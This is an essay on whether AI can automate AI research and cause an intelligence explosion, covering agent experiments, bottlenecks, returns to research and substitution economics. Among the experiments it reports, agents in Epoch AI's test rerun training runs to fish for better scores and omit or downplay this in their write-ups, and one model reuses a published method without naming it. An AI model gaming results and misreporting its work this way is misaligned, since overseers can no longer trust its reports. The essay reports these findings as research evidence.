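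It is much harder to know in advance which parts to join. A researcher with 100 known techniques could combine them three at a time in 161,700 ways. If each test took one GPU-hour at $2 an hour, testing every combination would cost about $320,000, which a large laboratory could afford. If each test took 1,000 GPU-hours, the cost would be over $320 million, and the laboratory would need someone with good judgement about which combinations to try. Mathematicians can tolerate far more wrong guesses.

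### Epoch AI's test

Epoch AI tested whether agents could find a new training method by themselves (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and asked them to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared their results with a method that people had published too recently for either model to have seen it.

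That method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, a model gets a single score for each attempt, so it learns little about which step went wrong. Many coding tasks also return text, such as an error message. SDPO has the model make predictions with this text in view, then trains it to make the same predictions without the text. Training one model to copy another's predictions was an old technique, so SDPO is a good example of the kind of combination Patel has in mind.

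Neither model found a method comparable to SDPO. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training, and at equal training time the figure fell to 15 percent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They reran nearly identical training runs and benefited from the random variation, and the transcripts show that both knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A person would have had to check everything, which reduces the labour saved by automation.

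Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning the source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and none of these attempts matched the original gain. Access to the method should have been enough if a shortage of ideas were the only problem. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck too.

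This is one task, and SDPO is a high standard, because most human projects don't produce a method that good either. Kirgis and colleagues also mention that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so its score may understate what the company's own researchers can get from their models.

### Research questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on the part of research that has no automatic score. They gave agents running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that analyzes tables have drifted beyond what it can handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate GPU time. The researchers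 who wrote the papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

They rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas got a 2 and the one on tables got a 1. The authors found the first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked data and dropped them too soon. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally new one in the remaining 110 hours. Both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

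About fifteen rounds of review by an AI did not help. The reviewer never accepted a draft and raised many of the problems that human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could use them as a reward in training. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewer could tell good work from bad or would have rejected any paper.

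The engineering went much better than expected. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed broken GPU machines on their own, and needed help only with a bug in the software that ran them. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they could not fix.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. To check whether the model or its software caused the result, the team repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's software. That agent found better data but spent all of its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and again produced no new method.

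Sol inflated the number that Epoch AI asked it to raise, but when Kirgis and colleagues gave it an open question, it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported that they had failed. This contrast is what we would expect if Wu's objection is right, because an agent can game the checkable targets that make AI research resemble mathematics. However, each test is a single case, and the set-ups differed in other ways.

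### How much of the argument survives

The claim about mathematics holds if limited to well-defined problems. AI research does have checkable targets, and the best are for kernels, code and pretraining loss. Companies do want recipes more than theory, but this supports the comparison with experimental science about equally well. The weakest claim is that AI can find new recipes by combining known ideas. Past progress may well have worked that way, but the agents in these tests could not do it, and some could not fully reproduce a recipe they already knew.

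These abilities may not stay that weak for long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that they are also getting harder to measure. But in November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including those two, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on samples of Epoch AI's own work.

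Scores on FrontierMath rose from 5 to 98 percent in 14 months, which is a reason not to read much into a score of 15 percent. But models probably improved that fast in mathematics partly because answers take little compute to check, which lets developers train on enormous numbers of scored attempts. A hundred thousand attempts at Epoch AI's task, at 3,000 GPU-hours each, would take 300 million GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, they would cost $600 million, about an eighth of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. Developers can instead train models on smaller, cheaper research tasks. If the skills learned there carry over to large tasks, models' progress in AI research could closely follow their progress in mathematics.

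## The argument from experimental science

Forecasters who liken AI research to experimental science argue that AI will have to wait for its experiments to finish, however good it becomes at research. Nobody can deduce which training recipe will work, so researchers have to test their ideas, and the most informative tests are large training runs. An idea must also get through many steps before it improves a released model, and the slowest step limits how fast this happens. If all this is true, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips gains little from extra researchers, human or AI.

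Lambert makes this case in his March 2026 essay *Lossy self-improvement*. He agrees that models are becoming central to their own development, but expects each round of improvement to lose part of its gain to friction. He thinks progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar view from the history of technology. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but are nothing like a separate species. The publisher O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as saying that recursive self-improvement, if it arrived, would probably follow the usual patterns too. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra sums up one reason, which is that products such as self-driving cars have to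 fail in real conditions before developers can fix them. Collecting those failures takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects.

This speed limit matters less inside an AI company, where an agent can learn to do AI research by practising on the company's own chips, without involving the public. Toner and colleagues point out that AI companies are unusually able to collect data on their own research. These companies might automate that research completely and still lack the data to automate other industries. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger against sudden change in the wider economy than against a software intelligence explosion, which depends on what limits the experiments themselves.

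### Trying ideas without a theory

Lambert expects agents to be good at lowering a single number, such as a model's loss on test text. But a lower loss doesn't always make a model more useful to people. He says over 90 percent of the difficulty in post-training is in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, where it is hard to improve one skill without damaging others. He thinks the best researchers are the ones who can make many ideas work together.

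Testing every combination of ideas can cost far too much, so researchers try only a few, and better judgement would let them try fewer still. Lambert doubts that AI will have this judgement soon. He recalls that people were excited about AutoML, a set of methods for finding model designs and settings automatically, during his PhD from 2017 to 2022, but it never changed his job. The precedent is fairly weak, because those methods searched among options that people had listed in advance, whereas a language model can read the literature and write new code.

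AI experiments also have advantages that drug trials lack. A researcher can log everything in a training run, stop it halfway, copy the half-trained model and continue each copy differently. A team with 16 ideas can run them all for a quarter of the full length and finish only the best four. This uses as much compute as seven full runs instead of 16, but it works only if the early results predict the final ranking.

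Some experiments still have to happen one after another. Toner and colleagues call this serial experimentation, in which even top experts need the result of one test to design the next. They discuss it as an obstacle for AI in other fields, but it also applies to training recipes.

### Do better algorithms make tests cheaper?

Forethought's argument that better algorithms let the same chips run more tests depends on what researchers need to test. If a laboratory has enough compute for 100 test runs a month and always tests on models of the same capability, doubling algorithmic efficiency lets it run 200.

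Better software may not let a laboratory run more experiments, because each test run may need to use a set share, say 1 percent, of the compute used in its largest training run. With a fixed stock of chips, the largest run uses as much compute as before, and so does each test. If the laboratory could run 100 tests a month before, it still runs 100, though on more capable models. The reply that experiments come to need less compute is therefore strongest where lessons from weaker models carry over to stronger ones.

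### Ten tasks, nine automated

The weak-link model in economics is a general version of the claim that the slowest step sets the pace. In this model, production requires many complementary tasks, so abundance in one cannot make up for scarcity in another. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applies the model to research. If AI takes over some research tasks and people keep the rest, output ends up depending on the people. Growth is then constrained by "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

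Suppose a research project has ten tasks that must be done in sequence, each taking a day. AI cuts the first nine to almost no time, but the tenth, a training run, still takes a day. The project now takes about one day instead of ten. Speeding up the first nine tasks further would barely shorten the project, but halving the length of the training run would roughly double its speed.

Here the task times simply add up, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5. Other values give very different results. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive a formula for the gain when machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes:

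gain = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is those tasks' share of total cost. If they are nine of ten equally costly tasks, s is 0.9 and the gain is 10^(σ/(1−σ)). The table also gives the gain in total output when AI makes the nine tasks only 10 or 100 times as productive.

| σ | Nine tasks 10 times as productive | Nine tasks 100 times as productive | Nine tasks infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|---|
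| 0.3 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 7.2 | 39 | 1,000 |

At σ = 0.3, nearly all of the benefit comes from the first tenfold improvement. At σ = 0.75, the ceiling is so high that it would hardly matter in practice. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling.

The table assumes that nobody moves to the tenth task. If ten researchers had each been doing one task, and the tenth required human judgement, the nine whose tasks were automated could help with it and raise the gain up to tenfold. They can't help if the tenth task is a training run. More chips could speed up the run if automation freed any, but the AI systems doing the research need chips too.

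Jones and Tonetti take their main value, 0.3, from studies of how easily machines replace workers across the economy. Most of those studies find values below 1. The history of computing also supports a value below 1. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that pays for computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If cheap computing could easily replace other things, businesses would probably have spent a growing share of their income on it. However, none of this evidence measures how easily thinking replaces experiments in an AI laboratory.

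### When the last task is already automated

In the weak-link model, growth can explode once machines do every task. Jones and Tonetti find that if the whole economy automated as fast as the computer industry has, incomes would become infinite around 2060. If automation continues at its broader historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. The draft is preliminary, and they took what they call the "heroic" step of estimating which tasks machines had taken over by asking ChatGPT.

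These dates are a poor guide to AI research because the economy includes much physical work that a laboratory doesn't need. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) also questions whether history is the right guide. In the past, machines took over about 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and people kept doing the hardest tasks for a long time. A sufficiently general AI could take over hard tasks much sooner.

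This is a good reply when the weak link is something people do. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of inverting a matrix, which computers do very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert. AI might learn to make that decision. But a training run is already automated, and a smarter researcher does not shorten the same calculation on the same chips. To save time, researchers have to make the run more efficient or find a way to do without it.

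Aghion and colleagues describe a bottleneck of this kind, which can persist even with complete automation and superintelligence. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but power plants have improved only modestly because the laws of thermodynamics limit how much heat they can turn into work. No known law similarly fixes the number of experiments needed to find a better algorithm, so the bottleneck in AI research may be easier to remove.

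### More researchers in the same laboratory

Lambert also doubts that a company could make good use of 10,000 AI researchers at once. A person who goes from writing code by hand to directing three or four agents gains a lot. Some people can keep 30 or 40 busy, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. AI managers could assign the tasks instead, though Lambert expects them to run into the same problem before long.

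One reason is that copies of a model tend to have similar ideas. Suppose a model is equally likely to propose any of 100 ideas. A hundred copies working separately would come up with about 63 different ones. Another 900 copies could add only the remaining 37. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) similarly objects that agents with the same training converge and that a self-improving system needs variety. A company could get more variety by giving copies different information, using different models, or having copies share a list of ideas already tried.

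In the growth equation, duplicated work makes λ smaller, but adding researchers always helps at least a little. Epoch AI's *Parallelization Constraints Could Delay a Technological Singularity* considers a stricter limit, a ceiling on how well research inputs can work in parallel. With such a ceiling, an intelligence explosion also depends on how quickly better technology raises it. If the ceiling rises slowly, strong returns to research may not be enough to cause an explosion.

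For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), Forethought asked five researchers from leading AI companies about a scenario in which 30 digital copies replace each employee and think 30 times as fast, giving a company 900 times as much cognitive labour. The researchers thought experiment compute would probably become the bottleneck. They also expected AI to learn much more from the same compute by designing better experiments, running smaller ones and choosing improvements that don't need large tests.

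The interviewees roughly estimated that progress would be 2 to 20 times faster, but stressed that they were very unsure. If every doubling of cognitive labour had the same effect, each would speed up progress by 7 to 36 percent. That is a small gain for so much extra labour, but at 20 times the usual pace, a laboratory would make a year of progress in less than three weeks.

### What researchers say holds them back

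Views were mixed in a larger set of interviews. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) spoke to 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Sixteen interviewees gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, but only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

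Fifteen distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the difficult part was telling good ideas from bad ones. One PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while models tend to learn what is typical. If AI produces ideas faster than anyone can judge them, more of them have to be tested on chips.

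Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. This counts against the sceptics, since company researchers know better how long their experiments take. But people who believe in automated AI research are more likely to join these companies, and the companies have a financial interest in optimism. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, so the sample is also small and far from random. How often participants mention compute also doesn't show how much it slows them down.

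*Interviewing AI Researchers on Automation of AI R&D*, an earlier Epoch AI study, reports that planning is vital but takes relatively little time, whereas coding and debugging take much more. Automating the engineering could therefore bring a large speed-up at first. The bottleneck might then move to planning and waiting for results, which would make up most of the remaining time.

### How other laboratories sped up

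Experimental sciences have sometimes escaped their bottlenecks by replacing physical tests with computation. Toner and colleagues mention robots that learn in simulation and "self-driving labs" that run materials experiments automatically. AlphaFold, another example, can predict in minutes a protein shape that might have taken a laboratory months or years to determine. But drug developers still have to run clinical trials, so a huge gain at one step has not produced a comparable gain in approved drugs.

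Simulation is harder to apply to AI training because the experiment is already a computation. An exact simulation of a training run would take as much compute as the run itself. Researchers can save compute only with an approximation, such as a smaller model or a formula fitted to earlier runs. Whether this works depends on how well the approximation predicts the result at full size.

### Why the two camps disagree about the same evidence

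Toner and colleagues describe four ways in which automation might unfold:

- In an *explosion*, the boost from AI grows from perhaps 20 percent to tenfold and then a thousandfold, and faster progress removes each bottleneck soon after it appears.
- In a *fizzle*, AI does more and more of the research, but the extra research brings too little improvement to keep the process going.
- Under *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computer science about speeding up part of a system, the tasks that AI cannot do limit the total.
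- In an *expanding pie*, progress keeps creating new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do.

The last two pictures adapt diagrams by Kapoor. The ten-task project follows Amdahl's law if the training run never gets shorter. In an expanding pie, an eleventh task appears. If that task takes a day, the project takes two days instead of one.

Optimists and sceptics can both explain away evidence against their views. If agents struggle with a mouse and keyboard, an optimist can blame the software that connects them to the computer and expect a quick fix. If agents automate more research tasks, a sceptic can reply that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check. Toner and colleagues conclude that it may be hard to confirm or rule out an intelligence explosion in advance.

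Even if an explosion comes, the experimental-science comparison is a good reason not to treat a hundredfold gain in coding as a hundredfold gain in research. But the speed-up could be limited and still be large. Patel describes a speed-up that would fit about six years of progress into one. If total research time is the sum of the task times, research can go six times as fast only if the steps that AI cannot shorten take up no more than a sixth of the time today. With a fixed stock of chips, that share would have to be even smaller.

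Some steps are far from meeting that condition. In the Olmo 3 learning-rate test, training took 36 of about 48 hours, so eliminating everything else would have made the step only a third faster. To make the step six times as fast, the team would have needed a result within eight hours, or a way to choose the learning rate without a test.

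## Diminishing returns to research effort

Waiting time delays a laboratory's next improvement, and diminishing returns make the one after that harder. Forecasters can't observe the returns to research, r, directly, so they estimate r by comparing the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research effort over the same years.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

If AI's algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is efficiency's growth rate divided by effort's, with each rate expressed as the natural logarithm (ln) of its yearly growth factor. In their rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, so r is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, the threshold between speeding up and slowing down. If efficiency tripled but effort only doubled, r would be about 1.6. If effort tripled but efficiency only doubled, r would be about 0.6.

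This shortcut fails when growth is uneven. A team that never grows still makes some progress, and dividing that progress by zero growth in effort would make r infinite. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) shows how large the error can be for Stockfish, a free chess engine. Between 2013 and 2024, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year, while the number of tests its developers ran per day grew by 23 percent a year. The shortcut therefore gives an r of 2.4, which would predict acceleration. The better method, fitting the whole growth equation to the same data, gives an r of 0.83, which would predict a slowdown.

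### Crops, chips and chess engines

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for the US economy and for four other kinds of software, including SAT solvers and linear programming. SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Linear programming finds the best plan under fixed limits, such as the cheapest way to route deliveries.

| Field | Estimate of r | Uncertainty | Measure of effort |
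|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 | Authors of papers |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 | Authors of papers |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | Authors of papers |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 | Authors of papers |
| Stockfish | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 | Tests per day |
| US economy | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06 | Research spending divided by wages |

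The ranges for the first four fields are 90 percent intervals. The figure for the economy assumes that more research speeds up productivity growth, which the data alone do not establish.

The best-known evidence on diminishing returns is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. It estimated that research productivity in semiconductors, the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, fell by 7 percent a year (quoted in the blog Conversable Economist, 2020). Van Reenen (2017), in a brief with the same title, reports a decline of about 5 percent a year for seed yields and a similar decline for progress against cancer and heart disease.

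Among these fields, chips have an r far above 1. Chip density doubled about every two years, or 35 percent a year in logarithms, while effort grew by about 7 percent a year, so r was about 5. Crop yields typically rise by only 1 or 2 percent a year. If effort grew by 5 percent a year to sustain that, r was between 0.2 and 0.4. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but each doubling of effort led to about five doublings of chip density and less than half a doubling of crop yields.

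These figures fit the two reference classes only loosely. Medicine and agriculture have low returns, as the experimental-science comparison would suggest, and most of the software estimates are above 1. But chipmaking has a higher r than any software field in the table, although it depends on expensive factories and physical tests. Stockfish's r is probably below 1 despite its quick tests and clear score.

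Part of the difference comes from the choice of units. If a chip's usefulness grew only with the square root of its density, measuring usefulness instead of density would cut r from 5 to 2.5, even though the research was the same. For the AI feedback loop, A should be measured in units where doubling A doubles the research that AI can do. Neither chip density nor crop yield has that property, so a forecaster cannot simply apply either field's r to AI.

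The choice of reference class can change the forecast a great deal. With λ at 0.6, each doubling of efficiency takes about a quarter less time than the last if r is 3.5, but about three and a half times as long as the last if r is 0.25.

### What the estimates rest on

The software estimates are less reliable than they look in the table. Apart from Stockfish, each uses a single number for progress, the average doubling time over the whole period. The computer vision estimate uses the nine-month doubling time from *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022). For SAT solvers, which have the highest software estimate in the table, Erdil and colleagues got a doubling time of two years by combining Moore's law with a remark in another paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

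The low figure for the US economy has problems too. Productivity and research effort rose together so closely that 66 yearly observations provide only about as much information as three would for estimating λ and β separately. The data could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. Even for Stockfish, the estimate of r is only a little more than one standard error from 1. Developers may also run more tests when they expect progress, which would bias the estimate.

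### From image recognition to AI as a whole

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), give computer vision the most weight because it is closest to today's AI. They think its r of 1.4 is too low for AI in general because it leaves out post-training and new capabilities. Their best guess is 1 to 4. They lower this range to 0.5 to 2 if the stock of chips stops growing, since some past software progress probably came from having more chips to experiment on.

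Davidson and Thomas Houlden work through the adjustments one by one in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Start with computer vision | 1.4 |
| Count gains in capability as well as efficiency | 2.8 |
| Add post-training | 4 |
| Stop the growth of experiment compute | 3 |
| Keep the scale of hardware fixed | 1.7 |
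| Allow for returns falling by 2030 | 1.2 |

For the second step, they asked how many extra copies of an AI would be as useful as a more capable one. They estimated a multiplier for r of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity, and chose 2. The fifth step accounts for methods that work only on systems larger than any tried before, which researchers can't keep finding if systems stop growing. For this step, they compared Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time for image recognition with a 16-month figure from OpenAI, which had measured progress at a fixed level of performance.

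These adjustments are reasonable, but most are guesses, and the answer depends on all of them. The final figure would be 0.6 without the doubling for capability, and about 2.1 without the adjustment for hardware scale. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which makes r above 1 only slightly more likely than not.

### How fast is efficiency growing?

The usual figure for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to data on more than 200 of them. The paper found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in pretraining falls about threefold each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that roughly agree with this, in which compute needs halve every six to eight months. One of the three is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario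 Amodei.

In February 2026 Anson Ho, lead author on the 2024 paper, revised the figure to about tenfold a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a best guess that includes post-training. If effort tripled each year, the change would raise r from 1 to 2.1. But Ho's 80 percent interval of twofold to 50-fold a year would put r anywhere between 0.6 and 3.6.

The range is wide partly because companies rarely publish how much compute they used. A researcher may have only a few models to compare at each level of capability, and small samples can produce absurd results. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair implies that efficiency grows more than 200-million-fold a year.

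Some estimates also measure how quickly other developers catch up with the leader. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16- to 60-fold gains per year among the models that reached each capability level with the least compute. Developers can often save compute by training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. This saving requires a larger model that has already been trained, so it is a poor guide to how fast the best AI can improve itself.

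Ho also warns that estimates of r may credit researchers with progress that came from larger training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that much of the measured gain appears only at large scale. Ho thinks this makes an explosion less likely overall, despite the higher estimate of efficiency growth.

### Counting effort

Research effort is at least as hard to measure. Total staff at the leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year, but that includes people who do no research, and new hires may be better or worse than existing staff. Academic headcounts depend on how the field is defined. A new speciality starts small and can grow much faster than the wider field, which makes its r look lower.

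A headcount also leaves out computing power. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the growth of staff, experiment compute and research inference compute, weighting each by its share of spending. Suppose a laboratory spends a third of its budget on staff and the rest on experiment compute. If staff doubles each year and compute grows 3.3-fold, matching the growth in the world's stock of AI chips, total effort grows about 2.8-fold. If efficiency triples over the same period, r is 1.07, compared with 1.6 when only staff is counted.

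Even an r of 1.07 would be too high for a software intelligence explosion, because only some of the research inputs grow when the stock of chips is fixed. Davidson and Houlden assume that thinking and experiment compute contribute equally to research, so an r of 1 when all inputs grow becomes 0.5 when only thinking grows.

### Progress that came from data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data. Millidge counts few true algorithmic advances with a massive effect in recent years. The main ones are reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, and mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. Both depend on good datasets. Millidge considers other changes, perhaps including the Muon optimiser, minor compared with the gains from data.

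Ho finds this fairly persuasive. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, which at tenfold a year implies a gain of nearly a millionfold. Their designs don't look different enough to explain that. However, some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very rapid progress.

The experiment by Patel and Han also supports Millidge on pretraining. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes the older dataset, OpenWebText, as about 9 billion tokens (word fragments) from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. Newer datasets draw on the whole internet, and for some of them a trained classifier picks the text most likely to improve a model. But the article cautions against concluding that work on model design mattered much less.

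If Millidge is right, estimates of r leave out an important input. AI companies spend billions of dollars on data, including work by outside experts who aren't counted as AI researchers. Progress would slow if AI took over the research but could not replace those experts. If AI can produce the data itself, recursive self-improvement could come largely from better data. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering pretraining text gives a one-time boost, since there is only so much bad text to remove. They think AI may be able to keep supplying new post-training data for longer, for example by designing tasks for reinforcement learning.

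### How much room is left

A forecaster can't tell from a history of steady progress how close the work is to its limit. A kernel running at 50 percent of a chip's peak speed can at most double in speed, while other methods have already improved by multiple factors of ten and may still improve a lot. As more parts of AI development reach their limits, r for the whole has to fall.

Davidson and Houlden estimate how much further software can improve by starting from human learning. They assume that the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10^28 calculations to train. A human lifetime of learning takes perhaps 10^24, so training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched a person. Allowing for uncertainty, they put this gap at two to six orders of magnitude.

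Davidson and Houlden then ask how much better than the brain a learning system could be. The brain has about 10^14 connections but takes in only about a billion pieces of data in 30 years. Language models learn most efficiently from about 20 tokens per parameter, so if the same rule applied to brains, people would have far too little data. They estimate that fixing this shortage could save a factor of 10 to 100,000. They add smaller factors for more relevant and better-presented data, freedom from the brain's physical constraints, better learning rules and direct communication between copies.

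Multiplied together, these factors come to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. The two researchers lower the top figure to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

Nobody has seen gains close to that size. The largest factor also comes from applying a rule for language models to a very different kind of system. But even the low end is a millionfold gain, or about 20 doublings, so a ceiling alone would not prevent an explosion from starting.

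A ceiling on software progress could still end the acceleration early. In the model, r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling, and progress stops speeding up. With a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away, the middle of the model's range, this would happen after a gain of roughly 70-fold.

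### Picking the low apples

All of these estimates treat research effort as one quantity, so that enough AI work can replace any amount of human work. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, drop that assumption. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, while an AI agent picks cheaply and quickly but can reach only the lower branches. The share of apples still on the tree is:

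apples left = w × e^(−px − qy) + (1 − w) × e^(−px)

Here w is the share of apples within the agents' reach, x is spending on people and y is spending on agents. The rates p and q describe how quickly people and agents find apples. Spending on agents appears only in the first term, so it cannot remove the apples beyond their reach.

Suppose 40 percent of a tree's apples grow within the agent's reach, and people have already picked half of all the apples, evenly across the tree. An agent with an unlimited budget can pick the remaining apples within its reach, which lowers the share left on the tree from 50 to 30 percent. This saves people about three-quarters as much effort as they spent picking the first half. Running the same agent again achieves nothing, and people then carry on at their old rate. In the standard models, by contrast, better AI speeds up progress permanently.

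Evidence from early 2026 fits this pattern fairly well. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on a small language model's training for about two days. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the training time by about 11 percent. Many of the changes adjusted existing settings, and some only changed the random seed. In the nanoGPT speedrun, two contributions from AI systems saved about 1.2 and 0.9 percent, far less than Muon's 21 percent. Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate that agents at that time could do the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work on such a problem before getting stuck.

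Newer models can find improvements that earlier ones could not, so each release may bring another burst of gains. Whether these bursts add up to self-sustaining acceleration depends on how many improvements are just beyond the current agent's ability. If each generation finds enough of them to raise the next one's ability by more than its own was raised, the process can continue without people. It stalls if few improvements are within the next generation's ability, even if many harder ones remain.

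The deliberately simple model leaves out the help AI gives human researchers, the cost of experiments, and the chance that one discovery leads to others. Human discoveries could keep putting new apples within the agents' reach, and frequent releases could make the bursts look like smooth progress.

Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do well at improving prompts and the software around a model, where they can test many ideas cheaply. They think agents can achieve a smaller share of the remaining gains in pretraining, because learning whether a change works at scale takes a long and expensive run. Repeated successes on prompts or kernels would therefore be weak evidence that r is above 1 for AI research as a whole. Stronger evidence would be several generations of models that each found larger improvements than the last, including in pretraining, without more people or chips.

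## Whether more thinking can replace experiments

If AI automates research, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could have a thousand times as much cognitive labour but no more compute for experiments. The resulting speedup in progress would depend on σ, the elasticity of substitution between cognitive labour and compute.

Thinking can replace some experiments. A researcher can save compute by spotting a bug before a run starts, or by working out that two planned tests would give the same result. If such savings run out, even unlimited thinking cannot speed up a laboratory's progress beyond what its chips allow.

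Economists measure σ by observing how buyers respond when prices change. If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to wages, a laboratory that wants the same research at the lowest cost will use about σ percent more compute per researcher. If σ is above 1, this increase outweighs the lower price, so compute takes a larger share of the budget, and economists call compute and researchers substitutes. If σ is below 1, compute's share shrinks, and the two are complements.

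### The ceiling on what thinking can add

The usual formula assumes that σ stays the same however much of each input a laboratory uses:

output = (a × labour^ρ + (1 − a) × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Output here is research effort, a is the weight on cognitive labour, and ρ (rho) determines the elasticity through σ = 1/(1 − ρ). A negative ρ means σ is below 1. As ρ approaches zero, σ approaches 1 and the formula becomes labour^a × compute^(1−a).

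If labour and compute have equal weight and both start at 1, and compute stays fixed, output has a ceiling when ρ is negative. As labour grows, labour^ρ shrinks towards zero, leaving only the compute term, so output approaches (1/2)^(1/ρ). This ceiling is 2^2.5, or about 5.7, at ρ = −0.4 and 2^5, or 32, at ρ = −0.2. When σ is 1, output is the square root of labour and has no ceiling.

| ρ | σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Labour × 100,000 | Unlimited labour |
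|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |

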